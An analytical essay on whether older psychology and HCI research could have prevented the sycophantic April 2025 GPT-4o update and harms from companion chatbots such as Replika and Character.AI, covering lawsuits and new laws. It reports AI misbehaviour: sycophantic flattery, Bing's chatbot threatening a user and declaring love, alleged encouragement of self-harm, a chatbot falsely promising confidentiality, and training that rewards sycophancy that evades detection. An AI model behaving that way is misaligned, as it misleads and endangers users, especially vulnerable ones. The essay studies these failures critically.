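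Human factors researchers have a practical reason to study sycophancy. A sycophantic aid makes more mistakes when its user is already wrong, which is when a second opinion is most useful. In Skitka's flight simulator, by contrast, the aid's mistakes did not depend on what the student believed.

Suppose a doctor is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and an aid that ignores the doctor's opinion is right 90 percent of the time. It will contradict about 18 of the 20 mistakes. If the aid switches to the doctor's answer in half of those cases, it will contradict only nine. Yet a test that leaves out the doctor's opinion will still show 90 percent accuracy. A reviewer who used that figure to judge how far doctors should trust the aid would recommend too much trust.

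## Would earlier engagement have prevented sycophantic chatbots?

Some AI safety researchers overlooked the older research. It is a much bigger claim that developers would have avoided sycophantic chatbots if they had listened to psychologists and HCI researchers earlier. That argument needs four premises:

- The older research contained knowledge specific enough to use.
- The people building chatbots lacked that knowledge.
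- They would have acted differently if they had had it.
- Their different action would have worked.

If each premise were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole argument would be only 24 percent likely.

The best test case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, and journalists later interviewed many of the people involved.

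### How OpenAI came to release the update

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

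Shifting weight from the primary signal to users' ratings can make a model more sycophantic even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply one point below an honest one, while users' ratings score it two points above. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the flattering reply loses by 0.4 points overall. If the primary signal has 60 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points. In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analysed, with β at 3, a model that initially flattered 30 percent of the time would end up at 11 percent in the first case and 44 percent in the second.

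OpenAI then checked the new model in several ways, including an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their behaviour with that of other users.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
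| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it and returned more often |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions of how the model behaves | Some felt that it was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The update had good numbers, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

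In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The programmer Simon Willison criticised that post as thin, but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). Besides adding a test for sycophancy, OpenAI promised in the longer account to invite volunteers to try some models early and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good.

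### What the employees added

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the April version of ChatGPT HH. In the A/B test, users preferred HH's replies to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users.

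The two accounts differ on whether testers had identified sycophancy before the release. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If OpenAI's version is complete, the testers noticed a problem they hadn't clearly identified, and knowing more about flattery might have helped them. If the employees are right, the testers knew what the problem was and lost the argument. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection, though the company had a reason to describe a decision as an oversight, and former colleagues may have had reasons to do the opposite.

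HH was also only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, because an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. HH was public for about four days, while GPT-4o remained the default until August. Altman received the first strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had in March, before HH came out. So even the right decision about HH would have done little to reduce people's exposure to sycophancy that year.

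*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) traces the reliance on users' preferences back further, to the training of the original GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models and vote. People who worked on the model told the reporters that engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

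### Whether the older research was specific enough

In Fogg and Nass's 1997 experiment, people thought better of a computer that praised them even when they knew the praise was empty. A developer who knows this should expect a flattering version to score well with users in an A/B test whether or not it helps them. Developers could also measure whether it helps, as Bickmore and Picard did with their exercise adviser. People liked the sociable version more but did not exercise significantly more, and the researchers could see the difference because they had recorded both liking and exercise.

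Both experiments are specific enough to justify one rule, that a company should not release a model based on users' approval alone. OpenAI could not have learned from them how much weight to give the thumbs-up signal, or that several changes that looked harmless could be harmful together. Fogg and Nass's experiment was also very small, and by 2025 developers had better evidence from Sharma and colleagues.

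HCI research could even have been used to justify training on thumbs-up ratings. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) gives designers 18 recommendations, including learning from users' behaviour and encouraging detailed feedback during ordinary use. A product team could cite both in favour of such training. Other guidelines recommend updating a system cautiously and telling users what has changed. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update properly because it expected the effects to be subtle. None of the 18 guidelines is about flattery, so a team could have followed them all and still released HH.

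The premise therefore holds in a weak form. Someone who knew the older experiments well could have derived the right warning from them, but it was not in a checklist, and the most convenient summary of HCI knowledge contained advice supporting both sides.

### What the developers already knew

The claim that developers lacked the relevant knowledge is mostly false of OpenAI in 2025. Cotra had written about sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had been testing for the behaviour since 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and were already developing tests. Its safety researchers had also sought HCI expertise by working with a team at MIT on the 2025 study of emotional well-being. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm from training chatbots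 to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The best reply is that a company's decision-makers may not understand the implications of what its other employees know. OpenAI's crucial error may have been misinterpreting its evidence. Suppose that one update in five is sycophantic, and that 90 percent of sycophantic updates do well in A/B tests, as do 90 percent of good ones. A good result then leaves the chance of sycophancy at 20 percent, because both kinds of update are equally likely to produce it. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of sycophantic updates and 10 percent of good ones. If they feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is sycophantic rises to 60 percent. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning shows why OpenAI was wrong to let users' measured enthusiasm outweigh the testers' vaguer doubts.

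If the people who approved HH had not grasped this, social psychologists could have taught it to them, but so could their own colleagues, who had apparently tried to.

Microsoft is a test of how much it helps a company to have people who know the earlier research. Its researchers distilled the 2019 guidelines from more than 150 recommendations in other publications, according to Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*. Another Microsoft paper, *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), reviewed about 60 papers on how overreliance arises, how to measure it and how to reduce it. Probably few companies knew the older literature better. In 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot made threats, and it told a Times columnist that it loved him.

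This episode counts against the view that access to HCI research is enough, but it doesn't show that the research was useless. Bing's failure was neither flattery nor overreliance, but it did violate a guideline that told designers to match the social norms users expect, because users don't expect a search engine to declare its love. The guideline gave designers a standard for judging this behaviour, but no method for discovering it in a model whose replies nobody had written. The publications also don't show whether the people who built the chatbot had consulted them.

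Microsoft took several more years to publish a procedure for product teams. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) leads a team through questions about what overreliance would look like in its own product, then suggests ways to reduce it and test the result. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft had used the same process on various products. Mihaela Vorvoreanu helped write the guidelines, the 2022 review and the framework, yet the framework still came six years after the guidelines. A developer that had only started reading HCI papers in 2021 might therefore not have had a working procedure by 2025.

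### Whether knowledge would have changed the decision

OpenAI had commercial reasons to prefer HH. By April 2025 the company had come to treat the share of users who returned daily or weekly as an important measure of success, and HH did well on it. A person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on users' preferences had produced a "wow" increase in daily use. Cheng and colleagues also found that people were more inclined to return to a sycophantic adviser.

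OpenAI's later behaviour is better evidence than its motives in April, because by then the company knew about the problem. In August 2025, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after users complained that the less validating GPT-5 was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

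That sequence is strong evidence against the idea that knowledge alone would have changed the company's course, though it doesn't show that knowledge had no effect. OpenAI withdrew HH within days and added a test for sycophancy. It says it also limited the influence of user feedback in later training and balances that feedback against expert review. These changes came after public embarrassment and, in some cases, lawsuits, so it is hard to tell how much the company would have done in response to the research alone.

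The commercial case for flattery is also weaker than it may appear. OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed political and social questions and another 198 got help with emails, each using one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. People rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed a moderate difference. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a company loses user approval by making its model less agreeable than usual and gains little by making it more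 so.

Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day shortly before OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Demand may have been higher, since some people might have used it if it hadn't required a subscription. These users' devotion exposes a weakness in OpenAI's first proposal, which was to train for long-term satisfaction. One of them wrote that GPT-4o was the only model that made them feel loved. A user like that would stay satisfied for a very long time, so a measure of long-term satisfaction would count the attachment as a success.

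OpenAI's decisions had different causes. It had no sycophancy test ready partly because it gave the work too low a priority, since it knew of the risk and already had people working on it. Treating the A/B result as reassuring looks like a mistake caused by lack of knowledge, though commercial pressure made it easier to make. OpenAI went back to GG knowing the model was sycophantic, because it put more weight on better maths and coding. In December it returned to user signals in response to competition from Google. Older research on flattery could have helped most with interpreting the A/B result, and hardly at all with the pressure to compete.

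Courts may change companies' incentives. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and then abused the trust this created. OpenAI answered that it had built protections that many rival products lack. Published accounts of HH suggest that its sycophancy was a by-product of training on approval, not a plan to make people trust bad advice, but the states' case doesn't depend on HH alone. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Costs on that scale give a company reason to look for harm that its users don't complain about.

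### Whether the remedies work

The cheapest remedy is an instruction. Naveed and Fain measured how well theirs worked by challenging the models repeatedly with wrong or alternative answers.

| Version | Agreed with the user's view on research questions | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

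The one-paragraph instruction reduced wrong answers under pressure from about 40 percent to 18 percent, a large improvement that still left many errors. The more accurate model was less pleasant, and the quality of people's final emails did not differ significantly between versions. A company looking only at the email results would see no reason to choose the less pleasant model.

Changing the training should be a deeper fix. Experts Fortune (2025) asked about the GPT-4o episode said there was no easy fix and that a full one would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. In principle, a developer can subtract from the reward whatever advantage unwarranted agreement has. In the earlier example, a model agrees with a false claim 30 percent of the time, and agreeing has a one-point advantage. A one-point penalty keeps agreement at 30 percent, however strong the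 training. But the developer needs a program that recognises unwarranted agreement. If it misses a fifth of the cases, strong training (β at 3) favours the replies that escape the penalty, and agreement rises to about 67 percent. That is lower than the 90 percent without any penalty, but far above the 30 percent the developer intended. The replies that escape the penalty would also be the hardest to recognise as sycophantic.

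Results from actual models are similarly mixed. As Yao and colleagues found, preference training can reduce or increase capitulation. GPT-5 is the most relevant commercial example. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers found that it had improved greatly in simulated crises, but less when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of any one remedy.

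Anthropic tested for sycophancy early, but Claude 1.3 still gave in to nearly every challenge from Sharma and colleagues. A developer can know about sycophancy, test for it and still release a sycophantic model. To prevent the problem altogether, earlier engagement with psychology would have had to achieve more than awareness and testing. Reducing sycophancy is a more realistic aim, and there is fairly good evidence that it can be done.

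### What an HCI-informed process would have added

An HCI researcher reviewing OpenAI's release process would probably have started with the A/B test, which measured whether people liked the model and came back, but not whether they were better off. For factual questions, researchers could check whether users left the conversation believing something true. For personal advice, they could ask a week later whether people had settled the conflict or regretted what they did, building on Cheng and colleagues' questions about apologies. For a business idea, independent judges could compare the user's plan before and after the conversation.

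Asking users whether the model was honest would not be enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do* that Cheng's participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies about equally objective. The emails in Naveed and Fain's experiment show that the choice of task also matters.

The reviewer would also have asked who was in the test. Microsoft asks product teams how the risk of overreliance differs between groups of users, such as people who know little about AI or about the subject of their question. An average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, equivalent to 560,000 people. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress at the time of the April update.

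How large a test the company needs depends on what it wants to detect. The table gives rough sizes for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change at the usual level of statistical significance, using hypothetical rates of sycophancy.

| Change to detect | Before | After | Needed for each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise in sycophantic replies | 15% | 30% | About 120 test prompts |
| Small rise in sycophantic replies | 15% | 20% | About 900 test prompts |
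| Doubling of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.14% | About 34,000 users |

HH would almost certainly have failed such a test. Its flattery was obvious to the public within two days, so about a hundred well-chosen prompts should have revealed it. Researchers could have written the prompts in an afternoon by copying Sharma and colleagues' feedback test.

GG is a harder case. Its sycophancy was less conspicuous, and a company that compares each update only with the previous one can miss a gradual change. Five updates that each added three percentage points would raise a sycophancy rate from 15 to 30 percent, and a test with 900 prompts would probably miss most of the individual increases. Comparing every candidate with one fixed older model would reveal the total increase. With that comparison, an HCI-informed process would probably have detected GG's sycophancy too,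 but OpenAI kept GG after learning about it, so detection might not have been enough.

Harm to the most vulnerable users would have been the hardest to catch before release. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find 34,000 for a test, but the test would expose them to the risk it was meant to measure, and signs of illness may take weeks to appear. Watching for these signs during a slow rollout, with a prior agreement on when to stop, would be more practical. The safeguards need testing as well. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) found that some designs reduce overreliance, such as answers in which the model criticises its own work, but warned that such measures can also increase it.

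Earlier engagement would have given OpenAI more evidence against releasing the update, but it already had some when it met to decide. Model Behavior's testers did roughly the job of an HCI team, and OpenAI overruled them. The most useful addition in April 2025 might therefore have been a rule that a doubt about sycophancy blocks a release until someone investigates it, whatever the A/B test shows. OpenAI has since promised something close to this, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether the company keeps its promise because they never see the updates it blocks.

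## Would earlier engagement have prevented companion-chatbot harms?

OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to flatter users, but companion start-ups sell attachment. A researcher who warned them that users would grow attached was describing what they wanted to happen. Research on how bonds form could even have helped them build stronger ones, as Bickmore and Picard did with their exercise adviser. Only evidence about when bonds do harm would have given such a company a reason to hold back.

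### Replika and the Italian regulator

Luka released the Replika app in 2017. By early 2023 it had about 2 million users, 250,000 of them paying, according to Reuters. Laestadius and colleagues had published their evidence of dependence among Replika users only a few months earlier, so Luka had built much of its business before that evidence appeared.

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that the app had no real age check and could endanger minors and emotionally fragile people. Luka then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Boles reports that some adult subscribers outside Italy took the sudden change as a romantic rejection. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app is still banned in Italy.

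The fine is the only official finding of wrongdoing against either company in this account, and it concerned data protection. The authority found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had not checked their ages. It did not have to show that Replika had made anyone dependent. Users' distress after the update is well documented, at least in forum posts, but the remedy caused that distress.

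Earlier research might have helped Luka most with that remedy. Attachment theory predicts distress at separation, so a company that took it seriously would have warned users and made the change gradually. Even this might not have been enough, since negative posts on the ChatGPT forum rose after GPT-5 although OpenAI had announced it in advance. The rise was smaller than on Replika's forum, which could be due to the notice or to ChatGPT users having less intimate relationships with their chatbot. A gradual change would also have left minors, one of the regulator's main concerns, exposed for longer.

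### What Google knew

Google is a good test of whether chatbot builders lacked the relevant knowledge, because Character.AI's founders came from there. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied companion apps) began a chatbot called Meena as a side project around 2018. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the type of model behind ChatGPT, later joined him, and they renamed the chatbot LaMDA.

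The team wanted to release the chatbot, even in a limited form. Google's leaders refused, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a former product manager. Some employees remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016. Executives also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November.

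Fox Business does not list emotional attachment among the reasons for these refusals. But Google soon saw how strongly a person could respond to LaMDA. In 2022 it fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had published conversations with the chatbot and claimed it was sentient. Lemoine said Google had considered releasing a version that May but decided against it after his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Google said his concerns lacked merit and that he had violated its confidentiality policies.

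In December 2022, Google's AI safety experts warned executives directly, in a slide presentation, that people could become too emotionally attached to chatbots, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Tests an AI Assistant That Offers Life Advice*. NDTV's *Google Is Developing An AI Assistant That Offers Life Advice* (2023) reports that they also warned that people who took life advice from AI could suffer "diminished health and well-being" and a "loss of agency". Google therefore knew of these risks by then, and its sister company DeepMind had published related warnings a year earlier.

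De Freitas and Shazeer had left Google a year earlier and would not have been in the audience. But they knew Google considered the technology unready, and left because they disagreed. A better-read reviewer there could have given the company another reason to say no, which would probably have made them leave sooner.

### What competition did to caution

Google research leader Zoubin Ghahramani told the Associated Press in late 2022 that it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce text without controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later (Fortune, 2023). By January, current and former employees of Google and Meta were telling interviewers about pressure to move faster, possibly at the expense of safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

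In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the company from launching its chatbot, Bard, because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* also reports that Microsoft staff had raised concerns about a planned chatbot ten months earlier, including that it could degrade critical thinking. Both companies launched their chatbots anyway. Google's head of AI governance overruled her team's risk assessment, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. She and other senior leaders had decided that a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers was appropriate.

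These disputes were mainly about accuracy and misinformation, and Bard was a general assistant, so they don't show that Google dismissed the warning about attachment. Google's later work is more relevant. By August 2023, Google DeepMind was testing AI on at least 21 kinds of personal and professional tasks, including life advice. A spokesperson told Confino (2023, *Google's A.I. is about to breach a new frontier*) that isolated samples of evaluation data did not represent the company's product plans. Testing is a sensible response to a warning and is not the same as releasing a product, but the company was now exploring a use that its experts had warned about eight months earlier.

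Competition weakens caution even if most companies are careful. Suppose five companies can each build a companion chatbot, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is only 33 percent. If better knowledge of the research raised each company's chance to 90 percent, the chance that all five hold back would still be 59 percent. Real companies are not independent. One release puts pressure on the rest, and employees whose project is blocked can start a sixth company.

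The financial rewards were also easy to see. Confino describes a chatbot imitation of the influencer Caryn Marjorie that acted as a virtual girlfriend for $1 a minute and earned $71,610 in its first week. At that price, customers bought almost 50 days of conversation. A company that charges by the minute earns less when it persuades a lonely customer to log off.

Character.AI was worth more than $1 billion by March 2023, although it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion. A Google spokesperson has said the company played no part in developing Character.AI's products. The deal rewarded the founders for launching what Google had refused to launch, although Google may simply have wanted them back.

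### What the lawsuits established

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She alleged that Character Technologies' chatbot app had caused his death. The most detailed public summary of the litigation is Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a guide to the court records published on an app company's website.

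The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out all the claims, and that the app was not a product under product liability law. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She did not decide whether the allegations were true.

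The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia dismissed the case in October with prejudice, so she cannot bring the same claims again. Her settlement was one of several. The terms are not on the docket, and the question about speech remains open.

| Case | What is alleged or was found | Latest state |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies and others | Alleged: a defective app caused a boy's death | Settled, dismissed 15 October 2026 |
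| Three other family suits against Character.AI | Alleged: harm to children | Settled, dismissed in October 2026 |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Alleged: the design put engagement before children's wellbeing and encouraged self-harm | Full complaint made public in October 2026 |
| Florida and other states v. OpenAI | Alleged: breaches of consumer-protection law | No ruling by 25 October 2026 |
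| Italian authority v. Luka | Found: breaches of data-protection law | €5 million fine in 2025, app still banned |

According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. That does not show that the chatbots were harmless, because a settlement leaves the question undecided. A trial would have had to consider what the boy might have done without the app, using his messages, medical history and expert testimony. The settlements ended the best chance so far to test such evidence in public.

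Kentucky's suit, filed in January 2026, was the first by a US state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The full complaint cites conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to hurt or starve themselves. Horwitz (2026) notes in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that it is unclear how people produced these conversations. This matters because a chatbot that gives an ordinary teenager a dangerous reply unprompted has a much worse fault than one that gives it when a tester pushes for it.

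If the allegations are true, much of this harm could have been prevented using what clinicians and child-protection workers already knew, which is that a service for teenagers needs age checks, a way to report problems and a route to human help in a crisis. Research on attachment would have added that a teenager in distress may turn first to a chatbot they feel close to, so the route to human help has to be available within that conversation.

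### Limits on minors and the sale of Character.AI

In November 2025, three years after launch, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A coalition of 40 attorneys general has objected that the company's limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026).

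Age limits are also hard to enforce. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that attorneys general claim the company holds data on more than 21 million US accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors. An age check that identified 90 percent of those minors would still miss 210,000 accounts. If it also mistook 5 percent of the adults for minors, it would lock out about 945,000 people, some of whom might lose a companion they rely on.

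Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million of debt. The lawsuits may have contributed, but a company that spends too much on computing can fail without them. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that courts have made companion chatbots unprofitable.

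At an auction in December, a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the Character.ai platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The buyer will receive adults' chat histories so that adults can keep using the service, but it will not receive the accounts of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December 2026.

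The transfer makes the privacy risk in DeepMind's 2021 list more serious. Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that, during a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. The chatbot could not keep that promise, because the company stored the conversations and can now sell the business that holds them.

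### Who could have acted

Safety researchers did not run Replika or Character.AI. AI-risk funders had no authority over either company, and reading every paper on robot pets would not have given them any. Google had more influence and could have made its 2024 licence conditional on protections for minors. Investors could have asked for the same protections before putting money in, and app stores could have required age checks.

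Funders can change what other people decide, and they could have paid for a trial of Replika while it was still fairly small. One researcher estimated that a study of people using AI would cost $300,000, about 0.2 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. A month-long trial in 2021 might have shown which features made adults dependent. Researchers would have learned little about suicide, which is far too rare for such a trial to measure, and they could not ethically have exposed vulnerable teenagers to the app to find out.

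Testing the chatbots themselves would have been quicker. Researchers can pose as a 14-year-old in distress and record the replies without putting a real child at risk. The attorneys general later used similar tests by consumer groups in their bankruptcy filing. A funder could have paid for such tests within months of Character.AI's release in 2022, and for a standard for companies on what counts as a safe reply.

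Advocacy might have had the largest effect, judging by what followed Garcia's lawsuit. Law and advocacy groups represented her, including the Social Media Victims Law Center. The center's founder compared the product to asbestos in a building's ventilation, as quoted in *Google-Backed AI Startup Tested Dangerous Chatbots on Children, Lawsuit Alleges*. Illinois and several other states began investigating the company after she sued. New York passed a law on companion chatbots about seven months after the suit, and the law took effect six months later.

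If a funder had paid for a test with damning results, published in January 2023, and legislators had responded as fast as New York's did, the law would have taken effect in about February 2024, the month Setzer died. Legislators rarely act that fast because of a test alone. Earlier advocacy could more plausibly have protected the children who used these apps in 2024 and 2025, or embarrassed the company into setting limits before any law required them.

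### The laws that followed

New York and California (Senate Bill 243) passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that December. The table compares their main requirements.

| | New York | California | China (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | Draft for comment |
| Reminders | That the chatbot is not human, at the start and every three hours | That it is AI, if users could be misled; for known minors, also a break reminder every three hours | That it is AI; also to pause after two hours of continuous use |
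| Suicide and self-harm | Detect the risk and refer the user to a crisis service | Follow a published protocol that includes referral | Have a person take over and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Emotional dependence | No specific duty | No specific duty | Watch for it, intervene and let users leave easily |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Lawsuits by injured users | Government regulators |

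The American laws rely heavily on telling users that the chatbot is not a person. Scheutz had doubted that this would be enough for robots, and many companion users already know they are talking to a chatbot. A break reminder may do more, since it interrupts the conversation whatever the user believes. The duty to refer people to crisis services has the clearest purpose, though it depends on the chatbot detecting a crisis that the user may only hint at.

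China's draft is closest to the research on attachment. Its rule on leaving would cover companion chatbots that plead with users to stay, a tactic De Freitas and colleagues had measured in commercial apps. But a company required to detect emotional dependence needs a reliable way to measure it, and researchers have not yet agreed on one. The company also has to monitor intimate conversations, and so collects more of the kind of data that alarmed the attorneys general in the Character.AI sale.

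An early version of California's bill would also have required companies to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that psychologists have long linked to compulsive gambling. The bill's best-known supporter was Garcia, who spoke as a bereaved parent. Legislators therefore had access to both behavioural research and personal testimony, but they removed the clause on rewards, which drew most directly on the research.

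Attorneys general mostly used evidence from outside academic research too. Their August 2025 letter to AI companies, published by their national association (NAAG, 2025), relied on internal Meta documents that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Luka, Character Technologies and Google, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Iowa Attorney General's copy of the letter defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. This definition is much closer to Cotra's sycophants than to the insincere flatterers social psychologists studied, so at least one idea from AI safety had reached law enforcement.

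Xu and colleagues argue against basing protections on fixed groups of users, because someone who is doing well may become vulnerable within months, after a divorce or a lost job, without belonging to any of those groups. They think blanket restrictions also fail, because lonely users move to less regulated chatbots instead of finding human company. They want companies to respond to signs of risk in the conversation. But they accept that age still matters, because a chatbot may shape what a child expects from relationships without any sign of it in the conversation.

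There is little evidence yet on whether the laws work. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors about two weeks after California's governor signed the bill, but it was also facing lawsuits and investigations, so the law may not have been the reason. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because chatbots are recognising more crises or because more users are in crisis, and it will not measure how many users got help.
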